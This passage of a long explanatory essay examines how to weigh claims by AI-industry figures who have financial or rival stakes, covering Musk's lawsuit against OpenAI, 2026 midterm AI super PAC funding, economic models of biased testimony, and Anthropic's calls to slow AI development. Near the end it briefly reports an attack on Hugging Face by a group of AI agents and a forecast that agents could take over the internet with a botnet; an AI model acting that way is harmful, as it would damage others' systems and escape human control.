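American law has a version of the charge in the doctrine of unclean hands, which lets a judge refuse a remedy to a claimant who acted wrongfully in the matter he is suing over. OpenAI argued that Musk had acted wrongfully by trying to hire its employees away for a rival AI business, Law360 reports. The jurors never considered this defence because they had already found that he sued too late.

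The doctrine is narrower than the everyday idea of hypocrisy. Competing with a charity is lawful, so xAI's existence would not have been enough. California's courts also ask how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the claimant's alleged harm. OpenAI's argument would have been strongest for any recruiting Musk did while he sat on its board and owed it loyalty. Tesla hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, in June 2017, eight months before Musk left the board. Anything Musk did for xAI in 2023 would be harder to connect with promises the founders made in 2017.

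The doctrine is also a poor fit for charity cases. In *Precision Instrument v. Automotive Maintenance Machinery* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let a company enforce patents it had obtained while concealing perjury. The Court thought the doctrine mattered even more when the public had an interest in the case, and turning the company away protected the public from dishonestly obtained patents. But if Musk had proved that OpenAI's leaders misused charitable assets, rejecting his claim because of his own conduct would have left the assets where they were. An attorney general could still have sued, because one claimant's misconduct does not count against another.

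### A private stake and a public duty

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from the Harvard political scientist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about doctors and researchers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. He described it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as money. The definition describes a situation, so a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict even if she never prescribes the wrong drug. Patients cannot observe her motives, so a rule that required proof of them would rarely apply. Thompson also stresses that the secondary interest, such as wanting to be paid, is usually legitimate.

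A conflict of interest requires a primary duty, which people who make this accusation often forget. As a donor suing in his own name, Musk had no duty to judge OpenAI impartially, and everyone knew his interest was opposed to OpenAI's. But he also sought the role of relator, which carries a duty to the public, and in that role his bid for OpenAI's assets was a real conflict.

OpenAI's leaders owe a duty of loyalty to its nonprofit, as the directors of any charity do. Musk's lawyers told the court that Altman ran both the nonprofit and the business while owning stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in other companies, including Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras. Those companies have since made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI, according to Law360. The lawyers put Brockman's stake in OpenAI's business at $30 billion.

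Thompson judges how serious a conflict is by how likely it is to distort a decision and how much harm would follow. Distortion becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows and as the decision-maker has more discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake for others and on whether anyone reviews the decision. Altman's outside holdings are large, and OpenAI's choice of suppliers affects the value of the charity's shares. If he left negotiations with suppliers to colleagues, the risk would be lower, though not zero, since he is their boss. None of this shows that OpenAI overpaid for anything.

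### Bias as a pattern of errors

To prove bias, an accuser needs evidence about the judgments themselves. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, argues in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard. Kitchen scales that always add 50 grams are biased, while scales that read sometimes high and sometimes low are only inaccurate. Similarly, a reporter is biased if their mistakes all favour the same company, but only careless if they make mistakes in every direction.

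Suppose a campaign group comments on ten safety incidents at OpenAI and ten equally serious ones at Anthropic. It calls for penalties in nine of the OpenAI cases and two of the Anthropic cases. This would be evidence of bias, whoever funded the group. If it had called for penalties in nine cases at each company, a large gift from Anthropic would still be worth knowing about, but the comparison would be no evidence that the gift had affected the group's judgment.

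Kelly also observes that accusations of bias depend on the accuser's own opinions. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely will think safety campaigners systematically exaggerate, while someone who thinks it quite likely will think the companies are systematically complacent. Both accusations rely on an estimate of the danger, which is what the two sides disagree about. Comparing how a group treats similar cases avoids part of this problem, because the accuser doesn't need to know how dangerous AI is.

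A biased source can also be right. A scale that adds 50 grams to every reading will still correctly show that a sack of potatoes weighs more than an egg.

### Can an advocate be unbiased?

An advocate argues for one side. If being unbiased means having no side, "unbiased advocacy" is a contradiction, and nobody should expect it of a campaigner any more than of a defence lawyer.

The phrase could also mean advocacy by someone with no private stake. Some people do have no financial stake, such as a retired engineer with no shares who writes to an attorney general about a danger she noticed. But she may still misunderstand the evidence or report it unfairly, and she may care a great deal about being proved right.

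A more useful question is whether advocates are honest about the evidence. On Kelly's account, bias depends on a standard, and the standard for advocates differs from the one for judges. American lawyers may choose the arguments that help their client, but professional rules forbid them to make false statements to a court or conceal binding legal authority that goes against them. A lawyer who follows these rules is doing her job properly, even if her speech is one-sided. The court relies on the opposing lawyer to supply what she leaves out.

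Unlike lawyers in court, campaigners often speak to audiences that hear no one argue the other side. They can mislead people without saying anything false, so there is a good case for holding them to a stricter standard. They should mention the best evidence against their position and say who pays them. They can do both and still argue for their side, and listeners will know that they are hearing an advocate.

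Money is only one of the things that might tempt an advocate to do less.

| Stake | Who often has it | Direction of the temptation | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Founders, investors, current and former staff | Whatever raises the share price | Some holdings, through filings and lawsuits |
| Salary | Employees, paid campaigners | The employer's position, or silence | The employer, seldom the pay |
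| Rivalry | Competing companies and their owners | Rules and lawsuits that hurt the competitor | Products and markets |
| Donors | Nonprofits, candidates | Causes and claims that attract gifts | Donors to some political committees, but often not to nonprofits |
| Ideology | Anyone, including donors | Evidence that fits a settled view | Past statements and choices |
| Reputation | Researchers, forecasters, officials | Defending earlier predictions | The published record |

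One person can have several of these stakes. Jan Leike, who gave a warning when he left OpenAI in 2024, now works for Anthropic. In 2026 he gave $400,000 to a political committee that favours AI regulation, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists another $100,000 to an affiliated committee. Anthropic might benefit if regulation slowed OpenAI down. But Leike would probably have made the same gifts if he believed what he said when he left, so the gifts alone can't show whether he was acting on that belief or in his employer's interest.

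OpenAI's staff are more informative, because their financial interests conflicted with their politics. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that the employees' political donations aligned with the side their competitor Anthropic supported, a choice their salaries don't explain.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026

Both of those committees were part of a larger contest over the November 2026 US midterm elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must name its donors. Nonprofits called 501(c)(4)s, after a section of the tax code, can also do some election work and generally do not have to name their donors.

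The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). It wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $75.5 million in donations in filings up to March 2026, more than 99 percent of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them.

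Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to oppose Leading the Future. The group is a 501(c)(4) with three affiliated super PACs, and The Spokesman-Review reports that it pledged to support candidates who favour AI regulation in the "public interest". Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group may use these gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate.

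Anthropic did not disclose that restriction when it made the first gift. Many news organisations assumed the money would pay for election advertising, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company explained the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thinks the confusion probably helped Public First Action by making it look as strong as its opponent.

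The restriction limits what Anthropic's money can buy directly, but the gift may still have helped the election campaign. If Anthropic pays for education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. On the usual reading of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) must also keep election work below half of its spending, so every dollar it spends on education allows it to spend almost another dollar on elections.

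Voters can't find out who most of those other donors were. By the end of September, the network's committee for Democratic candidates, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had raised $20.7 million, and Transformer lists about three-quarters of it as coming from the nonprofit Public First Action. The super PAC truthfully names the nonprofit as its donor, but the nonprofit doesn't have to name its own donors. Known donors to the super PACs include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. He and other Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million in all, Citation Needed reports. Leading the Future also has an affiliated nonprofit with undisclosed donors, Build American AI, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

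| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known funders | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, $75 million | Anthropic, $40 million, barred from election use; Anthropic employees, about $3.2 million |
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Public First supplied its own total. Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, uses federal filings to track money spent directly for or against candidates. Its figures are lower, at $37.3 million for Leading the Future and $23.3 million for Public First, the latter counted before the election.

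Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of what voters wanted, because it backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October the AI committees had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had done the same. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman gave a newsletter the combined success rate of about 92 percent, which is roughly correct but gives a false idea of the group's influence.

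The largest fight between the two networks was a Democratic primary in New York City, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the winner did not share Leading the Future's views either. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. He won, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

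In the South Carolina contest, Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost a seat her party normally holds easily. Carson called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". He had some grounds, since two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. But Republicans did badly in many places, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes much of the anger to the cost of living and the war in Iran. Graham's defeat is therefore weaker evidence of voters' views on AI than Carson suggested.

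Some campaigners see little difference between the two networks. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, describes both as vehicles for a few companies, executives and investors, who gave more than $180 million to influence rules for their own industry. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action told The New Republic, in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, that he would prefer none of these committees to exist but, since the courts allow them, would rather have some of the money on the side of regulation. The two views are consistent, because a donor may have far too much influence and still be right about the policy.

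NDTV Profit reports that Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a further $25 million, but withdrew after employees at OpenAI, his own company, objected to the campaign against Bores.

### Philanthropists and lobbyists

AI safety groups also depend on a few rich people. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens with a paper value of about $665 million.

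These donors have financial ties to the companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017. A safety group with a grant from either man may therefore look like an ally of Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, but worry about AI could explain both the grants and the investments. Someone with that worry might fund research into AI's dangers and also back a company that promises to be careful. In that case, ideology would explain the grants better than financial interest would, and selling the shares would not change the donor's mind.

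Companies spend much less on lobbying than their leaders and investors spend on elections. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000, according to federal disclosures, and each reported about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is about 13 times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, but it lobbies on many subjects and doesn't have to disclose how much it spent on AI. OpenSecrets, which compiles these reports, counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before.

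### Bootleggers and Baptists

The American economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why moral campaigners and people who stand to profit so often support the same rule. His example was the laws that stopped shops in the American South from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they removed legal competition for a day each week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had an incentive to help those politicians quietly.

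The alliance can also affect what a rule requires. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which Yandle discussed, in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers to remove sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted clean air, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner coal from the West. A limit on emissions would have let each power station choose whichever was cheaper, scrubbers or low-sulphur coal, but it would not have protected the eastern mines.

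In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI safety. In his account, the Baptists sincerely fear the technology, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and free models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

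A new rule that costs every developer the same amount does favour large companies. If it cost $5 million a year, OpenAI, with revenue of about $10 billion a quarter, would barely notice, while a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would lose half of it. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model could have this effect. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, and critics understandably asked whom a licence would keep out.

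California's SB 53 is harder to describe this way, because its main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company just above that line would pay at most 1 percent of its revenue under the imaginary $5 million rule, and the start-up would pay nothing. Smaller companies could still suffer if legislators lowered the threshold or if large customers demanded the same paperwork from everyone.

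The charge also assumes that the big companies want regulation, but Brockman and some of the industry's largest investors spent tens of millions of dollars opposing it. Anthropic might still gain an advantage over OpenAI from a rule that burdened them both. A company that already pays for extensive safety tests loses little if the law requires them, and its competitors may lose more. Andreessen has invested in many of the companies that would benefit from light regulation. His side also has sincere advocates, who argue that AI will cure diseases or that America must stay ahead of China. But a single federal rulebook that cancelled stricter state laws would also be worth a lot to its investors.

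Examining each proposal is more productive than asking whether a company is a bootlegger. Anthropic supports independent evaluation of the most capable models, civil penalties for unsafe practices and a government power to block dangerous releases. All three would also apply to Anthropic, and a regulator could block the release of its most valuable product. Anthropic also wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and presents this as a matter of national security. That argument may be sound, but the rule would also protect Anthropic from companies that copy its models, so legislators have more reason to seek evidence from someone who doesn't sell models.

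## What can be learned from an advocate with a stake

The people who know most about a frontier developer usually own part of it, work for it or compete with it. Anyone who ignored them for that reason would learn very little about these companies. We can use probability theory to decide how much to discount what they say because of their stakes.

### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

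Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company is unsafe, and then hears a warning about it. To revise that estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the listener also needs to know how likely the warning would be if the company were unsafe and how likely it would be if the company were safe. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rule works.

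Suppose 300 of 1,000 such companies are unsafe. A neutral expert warns about 80 percent of the unsafe ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the safe ones. The expert gives 240 correct warnings and 70 false alarms, so 77 percent of the warnings are right. A rival warns about 95 percent of the unsafe companies but also 80 percent of the safe ones, because any warning might win him customers. He gives 285 correct warnings and 560 false alarms, so only 34 percent of his warnings are right.

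| Evidence | Chance of it if the company is unsafe | Chance of it if the company is safe | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral expert warns | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| A rival warns | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| An insider gives up equity to warn | 40% | 2% | 90% |
| A document the rival produces, taken alone | 60% | 5% | 84% |

The rival hardly ever misses an unsafe company, but his warning barely changes the estimate because he would probably have given it even if the company were safe. His silence would be more informative, because he says nothing about 15 of the unsafe companies and 140 of the safe ones. A listener who hears no complaint from him should therefore lower the estimate to about 10 percent. The insider keeps quiet about most unsafe companies, but she almost never gives up her shares to warn about a safe one.

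The figure for the document assumes that someone came across it by chance. A rival's lawyers are more likely to read thousands of pages and show the court the worst one. With five independent chances to find a document this damaging, they would find at least one at 23 percent of the safe companies, so the estimate would rise only to 65 percent. The document is just as authentic either way, but listeners need to know how many others the lawyers read and left out.

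### Talk that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it without penalty and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey information, but conveys less the more the speaker's aims differ from the listener's.

Suppose the danger of an AI model is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A rival knows the level and reports it to a regulator. The regulator wants precautions that exactly match the danger, while the rival wants them 10 points stricter. If the regulator believed exact figures, the rival would report a level 10 points too high. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, and the rival would then add more, so exact figures would soon be uninformative.

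The regulator can still believe the rival if he gives a cruder message, saying only that the danger is "low", meaning below 30, or "high". The regulator responds with precautions of 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the true danger is 20, the rival wants precautions of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he has no reason to exaggerate. If the danger is 40, he wants 50 and truthfully says "high". But if he wanted precautions 25 points or more above the regulator's choice, he would exaggerate even with this simple message, and the regulator would learn nothing from him.

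The model assumes that the regulator knows what the rival wants and that the rival knows how dangerous the AI is. Both assumptions are doubtful in disputes about AI. A chief executive may want strict rules for the industry and lenient ones for his own company, and nobody can measure the danger of a system that hasn't been built yet. The model also covers only one conversation. People who expect to speak again have a reputation to protect, at least if their listeners can eventually find out whether they were right.

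Speakers can also back their words with a costly signal, an act that someone with the suspected motive would be unwilling to perform. How much the speaker gives up matters less than whether someone with that motive would refuse to give it up. Musk's offer to give any damages to OpenAI's charity was good evidence that he was not suing for the money, but almost no evidence against the suspicion that he was trying to cripple a competitor.

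### Evidence from opposing sides

Other models concern evidence that people can check. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied speakers who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a regulator knows that a developer ran ten safety tests, and the developer publishes seven good results. The regulator should assume that the other three went badly. A developer whose missing results were only mediocre would then gain by publishing them. Withholding results therefore suggests that they are even worse, until only a developer with the worst possible results has nothing to gain by publishing. A sceptical regulator can therefore get the truth from a single interested party.

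A regulator who takes the seven results at face value needs help from competitors. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make up for a regulator's naivety if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This requires that, whenever the regulator is about to make a wrong decision, some party prefers the right one and can prove the case for it.

Secrecy makes both routes harder. Outsiders seldom know how many tests a developer ran, so they can't tell what is missing. The Hill reports that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter in 2024 complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. Musk got Greg Brockman's private notes only through a lawsuit, and few other critics have had such access.

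Competition also fails if all the rivals want the same thing. Established developers might each gain from safety standards they wrote together, and then none would have a reason to bring evidence against the standards. Start-ups and users might have one, but they know much less about what happens inside the established companies.

The large developers disagree on some questions. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison describes an open letter of July 2026 in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign it, and three days later published its own position, which stressed the danger that people would misuse such models for cyber or biological attacks. The public could therefore hear well-informed companies argue against one another about open-weight models.

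In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why two partisans may search harder for evidence than one neutral investigator. They assume that nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so pay can depend only on the resulting decision. Suppose a commission will tighten the rules if it sees only evidence of danger, relax them if it sees only evidence of safety, and change nothing if it sees both or neither. A neutral investigator paid only if the rules change has a reason to stop once she finds evidence on one side, because evidence on the other would cancel it and lose her the fee. If she is paid only when the rules stay the same, she does best by not looking at all. Two opposing advocates, each paid for a decision in their favour, both have a reason to search.

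The argument leaves out curiosity and professional pride, which make some neutral investigators thorough. It also holds only if both sides have enough money. If a developer can pay for ten searches and a campaign group for two, and each search has a 20 percent chance of finding something useful, the developer will on average find five times as much evidence even if the merits are equal. Musk and OpenAI had equal time in court, but that would not have helped a critic who couldn't afford the years of preparation. Dewatripont and Tirole recognize that advocates have a reason to hide whatever hurts their side.

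### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter's 1,134 initial signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

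These people's argument was less clearly against their own interests than it first appears. Many employees of AI companies own shares, which might lose value if governments slowed the industry down. But the letter called only for the means to slow it down if that ever became necessary, and it committed no company to anything in the meantime.

The signatories also ran little risk of annoying their employers. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Signing a letter that your employer endorses is a much weaker signal than signing one it dislikes. Six of the 13 people behind the 2024 letter chose to remain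 anonymous, which suggests they thought being named might harm them.

The 1,200 signatures are also weaker evidence than 1,200 independent warnings would be, because many of the signers probably relied on the same internal reports and public incidents, and on one another's opinions. In the invented example, a warning from a second neutral expert would raise the estimate from 77 to 96 percent if that expert had examined the company independently, but would leave it at 77 if the expert had simply taken the first one's word.

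A sceptic might add that the letter gave the companies an excuse. Axios reports that the signatories acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone. If that is true, they had a good reason to ask the government for help, since an agreement that bound everyone would let each company be careful without falling behind. But every company can also use the same argument to justify continuing at full speed until a government acts.

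The letter is still useful evidence about opinion inside the industry. After July 2026, it would be hard to claim that only outsiders worried about the pace of AI development, because so many of the people responsible for it had said publicly that they might need to slow it down. The letter is much weaker evidence that any particular system is dangerous, because the signatories revealed nothing about specific systems.

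### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher, giving up equity that would have begun to vest two months later, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He announced his resignation in a post that had more than 115 million views within days, writing that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

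Listeners can learn more from when he resigned than from the resignation itself. If money had been his main concern, he could have stayed for two more months, kept the shares and published the same post. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which might in principle have gained from bad news about Anthropic, but he criticised both companies. He wrote that neither was "acting responsibly", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and that they were racing towards AI systems that could improve themselves. The post could easily have reduced the value of his OpenAI shares.

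Sceptics point to rewards other than money. The Blaze's opinion article *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that raising the alarm about AI has become a way to gain fame and political influence, and asks which decisions endangered people and what evidence shows it. Another opinion article, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), says that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon. If so, the warning was less spontaneous than it looked, but sincere people also want publicity for their warnings.

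Fame weakens the signal in another way, because giving up the shares made Coxon's story more newsworthy, and the attention may have partly compensated him for the loss. The insider's warning in the table raises the estimate to 90 percent because only 2 percent of insiders at safe companies would give up their equity to warn. If the prospect of fame led 10 percent of them to do it, her warning would raise the estimate only to 63 percent. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it could rise if the public rewards people like Coxon.

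Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but some of what he believed was about the future. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His evidence is therefore mildly reassuring about Anthropic's conduct at the time. It is also fairly credible, because the admission was inconvenient for his message, although he had been at the company for only four months.

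Coxon knew more about his colleagues' opinions, and one of them supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, so he had more reason than Coxon to protect its reputation. Greater alarm might bring his team more staff and money, but publicly admitting that the company had not solved the problem he worked on would be an odd way to ask for them.

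### Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei made his own case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators work inside the company without waiting for anyone else to act.

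Some of Amodei's arguments are easier to check than others. Hugging Face and outside investigators also described the July attack, so readers don't have to rely on his account. His forecast about the botnet is harder to check because it depends on his judgment of models that did not yet exist, and outsiders couldn't see most of the evidence he was using.

Amodei had something to lose, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that the banks handling the sale might lower their valuation of the company or postpone the sale. But John Coffee, an expert on securities law at Columbia Law School, told the paper that disclosing risks before the sale limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. That protection covers the company's official filings, not an essay on its chief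 executive's website, but it means that being frank about danger doesn't always cost a company money.

Altman responded by putting off OpenAI's own listing, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, although this too looked like a sacrifice. The Hindustan Times noted that the company had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

Sceptics have read the essay in different ways. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings that range from marketing before a share sale to a proposal far too weak for the danger. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers that could not afford to comply. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomes the appeal but suggests it might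 be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation, and raises the question of who would choose the evaluators. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he did not claim his plan would be a sacrifice.

He had also changed his mind, which is a kind of evidence unavailable from people who always give the same warning. In the essay he wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were then too weak for a delay to teach anyone much. A person who rejected a slowdown then and asked for one in 2026 may well have seen something new. But his interests had changed as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was by then winning the race, and a company in the lead has less to fear from a slower race. Either the new danger or the company's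 new lead would explain why he changed his mind.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. They are bitter rivals, but all three might have gained from common limits, so their agreement supports the essay less than it would if at least one of them had stood to gain by objecting. President Trump made a cruder version of this point when he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His question is a fair reason for suspicion, but a rule can be good for both a company and the public.

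Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Wilcox. The New Indian Express had earlier reported expectations of more than $2 trillion. Many things affect the price of a share sale, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the essay.

### What Anthropic did next

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel announcing that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company's safety work was not ready, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

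A delay like this is a better signal than an essay, because a company that cared only about winning would hate to lose six weeks. But the signal is not very strong. Anthropic continued small-scale research and could still sell its existing models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company postponed training for safety or because it wasn't ready to start. Evaluators inside the company could check, but thezvi doubts, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the companies have given evaluators the full access they promised.

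Caution can also bring a company benefits that offset its drawbacks. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. This is a clever way to make competitors copy good behaviour. But it also means that a responsible practice may be less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than it seems, because it helps the company hire people its rivals want.

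Anthropic also tried out a rule that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use the model for research intended to make the next generation more capable. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The longer legal wait fits his argument that a company can't safely slow down very much on its own, since a long wait would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if everyone had to observe it. It fits the sceptics' view equally well, because it would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

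Other parts of the sequel weaken the suspicions about his motives. Amodei wanted the law to cover only frontier companies, which would spare most of the newcomers that The American Conservative worried about. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness even if they had obeyed the rules. A chief executive mainly trying to pre-empt regulation would hardly ask for all of that. But proposals are easy to make, so Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence.

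Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still thinks that the industry should not regulate itself and that Amodei has too much power. A listener could therefore find Amodei's account of the danger convincing and still reject his claim to a role in deciding how fast the industry should go.

### How Public Citizen used Musk's complaint

Other people can use an interested party's evidence without taking that party's side. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, did this in 2024 after Musk sued OpenAI. It asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether OpenAI still deserved its nonprofit status, according to the group's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. Earlier that year, the group had asked Bonta to review the matter, so it was not simply following Musk.

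The letter repeated some of Musk's claims, including one that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models, allegedly to make more money. Readers could check whether OpenAI had stopped publishing these details by comparing its older and newer technical papers, but this would not show the company's motive. Public Citizen's headline said that the lawsuit "provides evidence", which was overstated, because a complaint contains allegations that the claimant still has to prove.

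Public Citizen added its own evidence. It pointed out that OpenAI was working with the robotics company Figure and had invested in it through the OpenAI Startup Fund. Citing Axios, it said that Altman, rather than any OpenAI company, owned the fund. The group argued that this arrangement was very hard to reconcile with a nonprofit that remained committed to its mission. The evidence was worth investigating whether or not Musk's complaint was true.

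Public Citizen then asked for a remedy that suited its own aims. It argued that if OpenAI's nonprofit no longer served its public purpose, California law required the nonprofit to dissolve and transfer its assets, probably worth billions of dollars, to other charities. It suggested foundations devoted to AI ethics and safety. An investigation might still have helped Musk by pressuring a competitor, but he would have received none of the assets.

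## How people judge an advocate's motives

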